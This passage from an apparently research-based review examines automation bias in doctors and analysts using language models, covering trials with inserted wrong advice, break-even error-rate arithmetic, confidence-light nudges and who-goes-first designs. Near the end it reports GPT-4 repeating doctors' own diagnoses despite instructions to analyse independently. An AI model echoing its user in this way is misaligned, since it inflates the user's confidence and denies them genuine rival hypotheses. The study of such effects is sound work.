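*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and Ayesha Ali at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran in the summer of 2025. It tested how a language model's wrong advice affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendation for each one.

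The researchers offered half of the doctors six recommendations without errors. For the other half, they inserted a serious error into three of the six. The trial's registration, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes subtle errors that a trained doctor should be able to spot. About 70 percent of the doctors in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

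The scoring resembled that of the American trial but put much more weight on the leading diagnosis. The best leading diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable one earned 9. Each plausible diagnosis on the list, each correct finding and each correct next step earned one point. An earlier registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), assigned only 2 points to the leading diagnosis. With the heavier weighting, the two results below overlap a great deal and do not count as separate evidence.

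| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of an error, because the second group still had sound advice on half of its cases. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, they must have differed by 28 points on the other three. If the 30 percent who did not consult the model were unaffected, the difference among those who did was about 40 points.

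However, the comparison group had correct advice, and no group worked without AI. The 28-point difference therefore combines any harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. A doctor who spotted every error and ignored the model would still tend to score lower than a doctor whose model had supplied the right answer.

Doctors given wrong advice lacked the help that correct advice gave the other group, which could account for most of the gap between them. In the team's earlier trial, access to GPT-4o raised doctors' scores by 27.5 points, so doctors given wrong advice may have done about as well as they would have with no AI. The two trials involved different doctors and may be too different to combine this way. But the second trial alone shows only that wrong advice is worse than right advice, so its design doesn't support the researchers' conclusion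 that the errors harmed doctors "by inducing automation bias".

Studies that include unaided doctors do find that wrong advice worsens performance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below what people achieved alone. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader detected 71 percent alone and 39 percent with the AI. The additional misses with AI are omission errors, like those in Skitka's flight simulator experiment.

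### The break-even error rate

Inserting errors lets researchers give similar doctors right and wrong advice on the same case, whereas the cases that a model gets wrong by itself may be harder. But the researchers also choose how often the advice is wrong. Qazi's team inserted errors into GPT-4o's advice for half of the second group's cases, so that proportion does not measure how often GPT-4o makes such mistakes in practice. Whether the tool helps doctors overall depends on how often it makes them in practice.

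Suppose that correct advice raises a doctor's score by 10 points compared with working alone, and that wrong advice lowers it by 18. These assumed figures add up to the 28-point gap between right and wrong advice. If the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the average change in the doctor's score is

(1 − *e*) × 10 − *e* × 18 = 10 − 28*e*

The average gain is zero when the model's error rate, *e*, is 10/28, or about 36 percent. The doctor gains 7.2 points on average with a model that is wrong in one case in ten, but loses 4 points with one that is wrong in half of all cases.

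The break-even error rate is the gain from correct advice divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from wrong advice. The trial with inserted errors estimates the sum, but measuring the gain and loss separately requires a group without AI. If the gain were 20 points and the loss 8, the break-even rate would be 71 percent. Someone who mistook the whole 28 points for the loss and assumed a gain of 10 would calculate a rate of 26 percent.

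A point on a scoring sheet also doesn't represent a fixed amount of harm to patients. If a mistake the model introduces is three times as harmful as one it prevents, the loss of 18 counts as 54, and the break-even rate in the first example falls from 36 to 16 percent.

The calculation assumes that the error rate doesn't affect how doctors treat the advice. But doctors who see a model fail in half of cases will probably start to ignore its advice, and they may stop checking it if the model fails only once in fifty cases. A trial with six cases per doctor is too short to show either change.

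### Errors that the model made itself

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) left a model's own mistakes in place in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, so their results allow the same calculation with real errors. They asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 questions each. After answering alone, the doctors saw an answer from CORA, a tool that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources, and could then change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, raising accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

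The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in 92. When it was right, the doctors changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 6 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy by 16 percentage points. When it was wrong, they corrected no answers and changed 17 right ones to wrong ones, which lowered their accuracy by 18 points. At these rates, the gains and losses would cancel out if CORA were wrong in about 47 percent of decisions, far above its actual error rate of 12.5 percent.

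The loss was smaller because CORA tended to fail on questions that the doctors also found hard. Working alone, they were right 52 percent of the time on the questions that CORA got wrong, compared with 73 percent on the rest, so they had fewer right answers to give up when CORA was wrong. Inserted errors can just as easily fall on cases that doctors would have got right, so one inserted error may do more damage than a typical natural one.

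The same counts show why figures for automation bias vary so much between studies. The 17 right answers that doctors gave up after wrong advice are 2 percent of all decisions, 18 percent of the decisions where CORA was wrong, and 35 percent of those where CORA was wrong and the doctor had started out right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, puts the frequency of automation bias "in its purest form" at about 7 percent, which may not measure the same thing as the 35 percent. In that experiment, time pressure seemed to make automation bias more severe but not more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a change in frequency.

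Another problem with counting how often doctors agree with a wrong answer is that doctors and models often make the same mistakes independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o ran during every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them.

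When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8 percent of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8 percent if they could not. About two thirds of what looks like over-reliance would therefore have occurred without the advice, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3 to 74.6 percent. The doctors had no other references to consult, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a normal clinic.

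### Sources and reasons that make wrong advice convincing

Doctors could check CORA's answers by reading the sources it cited. Before deciding on a final answer, they rated whether each source supported CORA's. When CORA was wrong and the doctor's first answer was right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they found no source that supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

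Chanda and colleagues see this as a danger of citations that appear to support a wrong answer. The influence could also run the other way. Doctors already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously, which would be confirmation bias in favour of the model. The researchers told doctors to judge the sources separately from the answer, but people may not be able to. Because no group saw CORA's answers without citations, the experiment can't show whether the citations caused doctors to give up right answers.

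Explaining the AI's advice also has mixed effects. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Written reasoning was beneficial in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, in which Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. Diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI, while those with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

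In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists agreed with about 30 percent of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when these came with reasoning, and with 25 to 31 percent when they came without it. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. The benefit of reasoning must have had another source. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75 percent when it didn't, and the radiologists may also have accepted more of its right answers.

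### A traffic light for the model's advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (June 2026) reported a trial of nudges as a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Nudges are small changes in how a choice appears that leave people free to choose. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups received recommendations with serious errors inserted in three of the six cases.

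Half of the doctors also saw the nudge, which, unlike cognitive forcing, required no extra work. A line at the top gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind doctors that it makes mistakes. Below it, a percentage and a coloured light showed the estimated reliability of the recommendation for that case. To set the light, the researchers averaged three models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent.

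Doctors with the nudge scored an average of 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) across all six cases. This average does not show whether the nudge made them more careful only with wrong advice or with all advice. The nudge might have raised scores by 15 points on the cases with errors and left the others unchanged, or it might have raised them by 20 points on the cases with errors and lowered them by 5 on the others, because doctors rejected some good advice. When half of the advice is wrong, both patterns produce roughly the same average.

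If the model is wrong in one case in ten, the first pattern would raise doctors' scores by 1.5 points on average, while the second would lower them by 2.5. The researchers planned to compare the nudge's effect across colours, which would help to tell these patterns apart.

The light may also have been more accurate in the trial than it would be in a hospital. GPT-5.1 wrote the recommendations and was also one of the three models that set the light. It may well give a low rating to an error that someone else has inserted, but it is likely to rate its own mistakes highly, and the other two models may share some of those mistakes. A trial using errors that GPT-5.1 made itself would test the light properly.

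Even if the light is accurate, doctors may not be thinking any harder. They could score better just by distrusting whatever comes with a red light, in which case they would be relying on three models instead of one. That may still be good for patients, but it isn't the independent judgement the researchers hope to preserve. The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so the reminder about ChatGPT's accuracy may have contributed little or nothing.

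### Whether experience or training protected anyone

Experience seems to protect doctors only partly against wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. In the main test, the researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time with correct suggestions and 20 percent with wrong ones, while very experienced radiologists were right 82 and 46 percent of the time. Since both groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, the experienced radiologists seem to have been better specifically at rejecting wrong ones.

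In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Their susceptibility to bad advice may therefore have little to do with AI, and a hospital that replaced the model with a second doctor would still have to worry about it.

The evidence on training is weaker. Every doctor in both of the Pakistani trials with inserted errors had taken a course on AI. The first trial shows that such a course does not make doctors immune to wrong advice, but it had no untrained group for comparison, and untrained doctors might have done much worse. In Skitka's experiments, students who had learned about the two kinds of automation error followed fewer wrong instructions, so some kinds of training may work. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the training as well as the errors.

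The trials also tested very few errors. In the first Pakistani trial, the 22 doctors who received flawed advice gave only 66 answers on the affected cases, all concerning the same three errors. The narrow confidence interval reflects how much doctors varied, but it is little guide to how much results would vary with different errors, which might have fooled almost nobody or almost everyone depending on how obvious they were.

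Written cases also make it uncertain how well the results apply in a clinic, because someone has already picked out the relevant facts. A doctor in a clinic has to decide what to ask, so a wrong hypothesis can also bias which evidence the doctor collects. But that doctor can also discover the mistake by ordering a test or seeing the patient again. The doctors in the Pakistani trials had about twelve minutes per case, no other patients waiting and nobody to harm, so they may have performed better or worse than they would at work.

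## Clinical trials of diagnosis lists and of who goes first

Doctors normally work from a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, and a language model can write one in seconds. If a model gives only one diagnosis and it is wrong, the doctor has to think of the right one unaided, whereas a list might include it. Such a list is a set of rival hypotheses, so trials of these lists test whether a model widens the range of diagnoses a doctor considers or narrows it to those the model listed. Some of the trials also test whether doctors should settle on their own diagnosis before they see the model's.

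### Lists that doctors added to their own

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested AMIE, a medical language model from Google, with 20 American internal medicine doctors. The 302 cases were diagnostic puzzles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two doctors read each case, and each first listed three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their own list using web searches and medical reference sites, while the other used AMIE, which had the case text but not the doctor's list.

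| | Before help | After search | After AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis anywhere in the list | 33.6% | 44.4% | 51.7% |
| Right diagnosis in first place | 15.9% | 24.3% | 25.2% |
| Average number of diagnoses | 6.41 | 6.92 | 7.58 |
| Average appropriateness, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.80 | 4.06 |

The first row understates AMIE's effect, because the lists that doctors later revised with AMIE happened to start out worse than those they revised with search. In 73 cases, doctors using AMIE added a correct diagnosis they had missed, and in 11 they dropped one they had listed. With search, they added one in 37 cases and dropped one in 12. These counts imply that the share of lists with the correct diagnosis rose from about 31 to 52 percent with AMIE and from 36 to 44 percent with search.

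A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, but length explains only part of this gain. Before getting help, doctors listed about six diagnoses and included the right one in a third of cases, or roughly 5 percentage points per entry. At that rate, the extra 1.2 entries would account for about 6 points of the 20-point gain with AMIE. Doctors must also have replaced some of their own diagnoses with better ones. Specialists who had read the full case reports judged the lists made with AMIE more complete and more appropriate, so the added diagnoses were relevant.

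AMIE helped doctors think of the right diagnosis more than a search engine did, but it was hardly better at helping them recognise that diagnosis as the most likely one. If the doctors' first choices also started out worse in the AMIE cases, AMIE helped somewhat more than the table suggests. The wider list is valuable to a doctor who investigates several possibilities, but much less so to one who acts on the first.

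Working alone, AMIE listed the right diagnosis in 59.1 percent of cases, so doctors also left out some of its correct suggestions. McDuff and colleagues think this was partly because doctors anchored on the lists they had already written. That is plausible, but every doctor in the trial wrote a list first, so there was no AI-first group for comparison.

Older software had a similar effect. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (2006) describes an experiment in which 76 doctors and medical students revised their plans for patients after consulting ISABEL, a program that suggests diagnoses. In 12.5 percent of 751 attempts they added at least one clinically important diagnosis, and they never deleted one. But in 44 attempts they deleted an important test they had planned to order. So a doctor can consider more hypotheses and still collect less of the evidence needed to choose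 between them.

### A list that doctors followed from the top

The trial by Spitzer and colleagues with 101 radiologists, which found a benefit of 12.2 percentage points from step-by-step reasoning, also tested lists of diagnoses from GPT-4. For each of the 20 cases, one group saw five diagnoses, with the most likely first and a short justification for each. The radiologists saw the advice from the start and gave a single diagnosis per case. Those with the list were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −4.0 to 9.0).

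The list contained the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, as often as the step-by-step version reached it. But the right diagnosis was first in only 13 cases and second in the other three. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own 63 percent of the time if GPT-4's explanation was correct and 80 percent of the time if it wasn't. When GPT-4 offered only one diagnosis and it was wrong, they followed it 25 and 31 percent of the time, respectively.

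That gap is large, but the two figures come from different sets of cases. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases and the single diagnosis was wrong in five, and the wrong answer may have been especially tempting in some of the seven. The figures also include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without AI, as often happened in the Spanish trial by Cusacovich and colleagues.

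Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. They cite research by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. This would explain why a radiologist did not think of a sixth diagnosis, but not why so many chose the first item even though the right one was sometimes directly below it. Those radiologists may have read the ranking as a recommendation. Alternatives also did little to weaken a recommendation's influence in Benk and Miller's word puzzles.

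If radiologists mostly followed the first diagnosis they saw, they may have done better with the step-by-step version because its diagnosis was right more often than the first one on the list. Someone who always copied GPT-4's first answer would have scored 65 percent with the list and 80 percent with step-by-step reasoning. That 15-point gap is larger than the actual 9.7-point difference between the two groups. The researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right and still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning. But unless they state otherwise, they counted a list as right if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in it, so the adjustment may not have accounted for cases where the first item was wrong and the second was right.

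How the list compares with having no AI also depends heavily on the analysis:

| Analysis | List compared with no AI | Step-by-step reasoning compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, no adjustment | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Adjusted for decision time and for the length of the advice and the answers | −4.8 points | +4.6 points |
| Only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format | +18.2 points | +16.4 points |

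In the second row, the list does significant harm. But the format affects the length of the advice and how long people take to read it, so adjusting for these can remove part of the effect the trial set out to measure. In the third row, the list does slightly better than reasoning. The percentages behind that row fit just eight cases, and radiologists with the list got 96 percent of their answers right, so GPT-4 must have been right in all or nearly all of them. This suggests that a list is harmless when its first item is right, but gives almost no evidence about what happens when it is wrong. The first row is the fairest overall comparison of the formats as GPT-4 produced them, though a model that ranked its diagnoses better could change the result.

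### Why the two trials seem to disagree

McDuff and colleagues found that a model's list helped doctors, and Spitzer and colleagues found no clear benefit, but the two trials scored doctors differently. The first counted a doctor as right if any of up to ten diagnoses was right, and the second accepted only one diagnosis. The closest measure to the radiologists' task in the first trial was whether the diagnosis that doctors put first was right, and on that measure AMIE's list also had almost no advantage over a search engine. Doctors in both trials seem to have found it easier to accept a good diagnosis as a possibility than to choose it over the alternatives.

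The number of answers a doctor may give also determines whether a model's list adds to the doctor's ideas or replaces them. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), 22 doctors in Japan read 16 short case histories. They had two minutes per case and could name up to three diagnoses for each. Half of the doctors also saw a list of ten diagnoses from an AI. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's list included the right diagnosis in eight of them and missed it in the other eight.

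Overall, the list made little difference. The doctors' three diagnoses included the right one in 57.4 percent of cases with the list and 56.3 percent without it. Doctors who saw the list did better than those who did not when it contained the right diagnosis (84.1 percent against 72.7) and worse when it didn't (30.7 against 38.6). The trial was small, and neither of these two differences was statistically significant.

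*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), a second paper on the same trial, reports that doctors wrote almost the same number of diagnoses with the AI's list as without it (490 and 485), but fewer that were not on the list (146 compared with 218). Doctors had only three places to fill, so those who took more diagnoses from the AI had to give up some of their own. The share of diagnoses that matched the AI's list was higher with the list by 10 points for the doctor's first choice and by 19 points for the third, so doctors mostly gave up their less favoured ideas. AMIE's users had up to ten places and could keep their own diagnoses while adding new ones.

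The results may also differ because of when the doctors saw the AI's suggestions. AMIE's users already had several diagnoses to compare with its suggestions, while the radiologists may not have thought of any before they saw GPT-4's top diagnosis. In the Japanese trial, most of the more experienced doctors said they had made their own list before checking the AI's, while most interns had read the AI's list first. In 25 percent of the interns' cases, every diagnosis they gave was wrong and came from the AI's list, compared with 9 percent for the most senior doctors. But only three interns saw the list, and interns know less, so this is weak evidence that the order matters.

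An earlier trial that used unranked lists suggests that the ranking matters too. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) asked 297 family doctors in England to diagnose nine simulated patients. The doctors began with a few facts and the patient's main complaint, then asked for more information and gave a single diagnosis. One group worked without a list. A second saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions, and a third saw one only after giving a first diagnosis. The diagnoses on each list appeared in random order, so that none looked like the recommendation.

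Doctors who saw the list early were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for those who worked alone. Like the radiologists, they saw the list first and could give only one answer, but the list helped them. This may be because the list was shuffled, or because it averaged 17 diagnoses and always included the right one. GPT-4's list left out the right diagnosis in four of 20 cases. A trial that showed some doctors a ranked list and others the same list shuffled would settle whether the ranking does harm.

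Doctors who saw the list late were right 65 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than working alone. The four-point difference between early and late may be due to chance, because Kostopoulou and colleagues compared each list with no list, and the plausible ranges for the two effects overlap a great deal. The late list was also shorter, because it left out diagnoses the doctor's questions had already ruled out. Researchers have nonetheless cited this trial as evidence that suggestions should come early.

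The early list did not noticeably change how many questions doctors asked or how long they took. If it reduced confirmation bias, it did so by changing which questions they asked or how they interpreted the answers, and the researchers analysed neither.

### Whether lists help real patients

The trials above all used written or simulated cases. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) tested lists with 1,204 real patients in four Swiss emergency departments who had abdominal pain, fainting, unexplained fever or vague symptoms such as weakness. During some periods, the doctors entered each patient's symptoms into Isabel Pro, a later version of the program from the 2006 experiment, and received a list of possible diagnoses. During other periods, they worked as usual.

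The researchers looked for signs of a poor diagnosis over the next two weeks. They counted patients who died, needed unplanned care, moved unexpectedly to intensive care or received a different diagnosis. At least one of these happened to 18 percent of patients in each group.

This result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The confidence interval runs from a 29 percent reduction in the odds of a bad outcome to a 30 percent increase. The measure is also imprecise, since patients can return to hospital for reasons unrelated to a missed diagnosis. When senior doctors reviewed the records of 50 patients with a bad outcome, they found a missed opportunity to make the right diagnosis in only 54 percent.

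The program may also have come too late to help. Doctors used it after taking the patient's history and doing an examination, so they had probably already formed a view. They also chose which symptoms to enter. A doctor who has settled on appendicitis may leave out symptoms that suggest a different diagnosis, and the program will then return a list that fits appendicitis. Isabel Pro is not a language model, and a language model that reads the whole patient record would depend less on which symptoms the doctor selects.

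### Whether radiologists should see the AI's findings first

Experiments on whether radiologists should see an AI's findings before recording their own began before doctors had language models. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. Earlier experiments with members of the public had produced conflicting results on whether deciding first makes a difference.

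The AI flagged a finding as present if its confidence was at least 60 percent, and the radiologists could see both the flag and the percentage. AI-first radiologists accepted 71 percent of the flagged findings, compared with 65 percent for human-first radiologists. That gap alone does not prove anchoring, because the AI was usually right.

The 60 percent cut-off allows a better test. A finding with 61 percent confidence is barely more likely to be real than one with 59 percent, so a radiologist who weighs the evidence properly should treat them almost alike. At the cut-off, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among AI-first radiologists and by 11 points among human-first radiologists. Few of those 11 points can be due to the flag, since the human-first radiologists had recorded nearly all their answers before they saw it. The 13-point difference is therefore a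 reasonable estimate of how far the flag swayed the AI-first group beyond what the evidence justified.

The flags had much less influence on findings that need immediate care. The two groups accepted 67 and 65 percent of the AI's flags for these findings, and 76 and 65 percent for the rest. Radiologists may look more carefully for themselves when a mistake could kill the animal. Fogliato and colleagues thought of this comparison only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

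Anchoring on the AI did not make the AI-first group less accurate overall. That group was right on 91 percent of findings, the human-first group on 90 percent, and the AI alone on 94 percent. On findings where experts seldom disagree, AI-first radiologists did better than human-first radiologists when the AI was right (96 percent against 94) and worse when it was wrong (62 percent against 66). If these differences are real, having radiologists go first improves accuracy on such findings only when the AI is wrong more than about a third of the time. The second difference is within the margin of error, so the true threshold could be quite different. But with a very accurate AI, a bias towards its answers will often do more good than harm.

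Radiologists who recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's findings had the opposite problem, later revising only 5 percent of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. They also found the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first did not take noticeably longer overall, but the experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a sizeable difference.

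### How readily doctors revise their own diagnosis

Other doctors were more willing to change their minds. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then again after reading PULSE's output. When their first diagnosis was wrong and PULSE had suggested something else, they corrected it 35 to 47 percent of the time, depending on the doctor. They also sometimes adopted PULSE's mistakes.

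These rates are not directly comparable with the radiologists' 5 percent, which includes disagreements where the radiologist was right. There are still two reasons to expect a real difference. The radiologists were nearly as accurate as their AI, while the junior specialists in hormonal disease had more to gain from changing their minds, because they got the main diagnosis right in only 35 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent for PULSE. PULSE also gave them an argument to consider, while the radiologists saw only a flag and a percentage.

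Across the 82 cases, with four diagnoses for each, PULSE listed 270 different diseases, more than any one doctor. The senior specialist listed 209, junior specialists 198 on average and trainees 148. The wider range could help a trainee who has never seen a rare condition. But listing more diseases is useful only if they fit the patients, and the senior specialist was at least as accurate as PULSE with a narrower range.

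*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 28 doctors who diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. They first gave their own diagnoses, then revised them in two steps. Their scores rose significantly after they saw a model's candidate diagnoses, but did not rise significantly in the last step. Specialists initially scored well above the other doctors, but afterwards the differences between levels of experience were no longer significant. With only seven doctors at each level, the study could easily have missed a remaining gap. No group reconsidered its diagnoses without the model, so part of the improvement may have come from extra time to think.

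### When the model reads the doctor's answer first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether it matters if the doctor or the language model goes first. Seventy American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, the same ones Goh and colleagues had used. They worked with a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's in a table and criticise each diagnosis. Twenty-seven doctors saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own answers. The other 43 answered first using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise those answers.

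The AI-first group scored 85 percent and the human-first group 82 percent. The difference could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a gap of about 10 points or more. The human-first doctors scored 75 percent using ordinary references, before they saw GPT-4's analysis. Some of their gain of about 7 points may have come from looking at the case again.

The AI-first group did 8.9 percent better (confidence interval 1.1 to 16 percent) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call "clinically actionable" decisions. These decisions were worth four points per case, so the difference is roughly a third of a point. The evidence for it is also weaker than it looks. The researchers analyzed the overall score with a method that allows for some doctors being better than others and some cases being harder. For these decisions they used a simpler test that treats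 several answers from the same doctor as if they came from different people, which tends to make a chance difference look significant.

Even if the advantage is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that doctors should let the AI go first, because the two groups differed in what GPT-4 saw as well as in what the doctors saw. In the human-first group, GPT-4 saw the doctor's answers and often repeated them, despite its instructions to work independently. Everett and colleagues examined 29 encounters from each group, all from the same two cases. In the human-first group, GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when it had not seen any doctor's answers. Lopez and colleagues found the same effect in simulations based on this trial's data, where seeing a doctor's reasoning raised the share of GPT-4o's lists with at least three of the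 doctor's diagnoses from 8 to 79 percent.

GPT-4's list had five places, so a list that repeated all three of the doctor's diagnoses had room for at most two new ones. Human-first doctors therefore received fewer rival hypotheses than AI-first doctors, which could explain a lower score even if they were not stubborn. Repetition also makes the doctor's own diagnoses look better supported than they are. Almost every doctor in both groups said that seeing GPT-4's recommendations had made them more confident in their list. For human-first doctors, some of that confidence came from seeing GPT-4 repeat their own diagnoses.

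Six of the 43 doctors departed from the instructions for the human-first system in at least one case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. In 10 percent of cases, GPT-4 left out the table comparing the doctor's view with its own. Even so, the human-first doctors' scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw GPT-4's analysis and fell in 12.

The doctors are harder to compare with GPT-4 alone, because the paper reports GPT-4's score as 90 percent in the abstract, 87 percent in the results and a median of 89.5 percent in the discussion. All three figures come from the same 30 answers, and the 90 percent may be the median rounded up. If 87 percent is GPT-4's average, it is the fairer comparison, because the doctors' scores are also averages, and the AI-first group was only about two points behind. The scoring was also partly arbitrary, since GPT-4 listed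 seven next steps in no particular order and the graders counted the first three.

In the earlier trial, access to GPT-4 had barely helped doctors on these cases. Everett and colleagues credit their system's collaborative design for the improvement, but no group in their trial used ordinary GPT-4 for comparison. Doctors in that trial also watched a demonstration and had to paste in the whole case, so nearly all saw a full analysis from GPT-4. Doctors in the earlier trial could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked, or nothing. They also had less experience with such tools. 32 percent had never used generative AI before, compared with 8 percent in the later trial.

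To separate the doctor's anchoring from the model's, researchers would have to vary independently whether the doctor answers first and whether the model's prompt includes that answer. AMIE's users answered first, and AMIE did not receive their answers. Their large gains suggest that this arrangement is workable, but nobody in that trial saw AMIE's list first for comparison. If the trial by Everett and colleagues had included a third group, in which doctors answered first but kept their answers out of the prompt, it would have shown how much of the human-first group's disadvantage came from GPT-4 repeating the doctors' answers.

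## Evidence from real work: records, transcripts and interviews

In most of the trials so far, researchers chose the cases and knew the right answers. At work, people decide when to consult a model, and usually nobody records what they thought beforehand. Researchers have examined financial reports, medical notes, chat logs and interviews to find out whether the laboratory effects also occur at work.

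### Financial analysts with an AI data platform

FactSet sells financial data to stock analysts. In December 2023 it launched Mercury, a tool that uses language models to answer questions about the data and draw charts. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) examined how analysts' reports on American companies changed after the launch. They used reports from January 2022 to October 2024 by 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokerages. This gave them 46,853 observations, each covering one company in one report.

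The researchers could not see who had used Mercury, so they treated a report as AI-assisted if it appeared after the launch and cited FactSet as a source. They then measured how much reports citing FactSet had changed since the launch, and subtracted the change in reports that did not cite it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected all analysts equally.

By this measure, reports citing FactSet gained 26 percent more distinct sources, 24 percent more topics and 21 percent more methods of analysis, such as ways of valuing a company. GPT-4o-mini counted these. The average number of sources rose from 19 to 24 in these reports and barely changed in the others. Analysts with FactSet also became more likely to publish within three days of a company's earnings announcement.

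AI therefore does not seem to have narrowed the range of topics in individual reports. But a report can cover many topics without considering a rival hypothesis. A report on the retailer could discuss interest rates, competitors and supply chains and still assume that extra stock explains the missing cash. The researchers also measured variety only within each report, so they cannot tell whether analysts using the same tool converged on the same topics.

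Despite the extra material, earnings forecasts became less accurate. Xue and colleagues compared each forecast with other analysts' forecasts for the same company over the previous 90 days. The accuracy of forecasts in reports citing FactSet fell by 0.157 standard deviations relative to other reports. If the standard deviation of analysts' errors for a company were 2 cents a share, that would be about a third of a cent.

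The loss was concentrated among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. It was mostly not significant among analysts with more time or help.

### Why the forecasts got worse

Xue and colleagues think that the tool gave busy analysts more evidence than they had time to check and reconcile. After the launch, reports citing FactSet contained a more conflicting mix of good and bad signs for earnings, and reports with more conflicting signs had less accurate forecasts. But that second finding may only mean that companies with mixed prospects are hard to forecast. The researchers also tested other explanations:

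| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI supplied worse information | Whether the good and bad signs in a report still predicted the company's earnings | No significant change |
| The AI padded the reports | How repetitive and readable the text was | No significant change |
| Analysts published too quickly | Whether accuracy fell further in reports published soon after earnings announcements | No significant difference |
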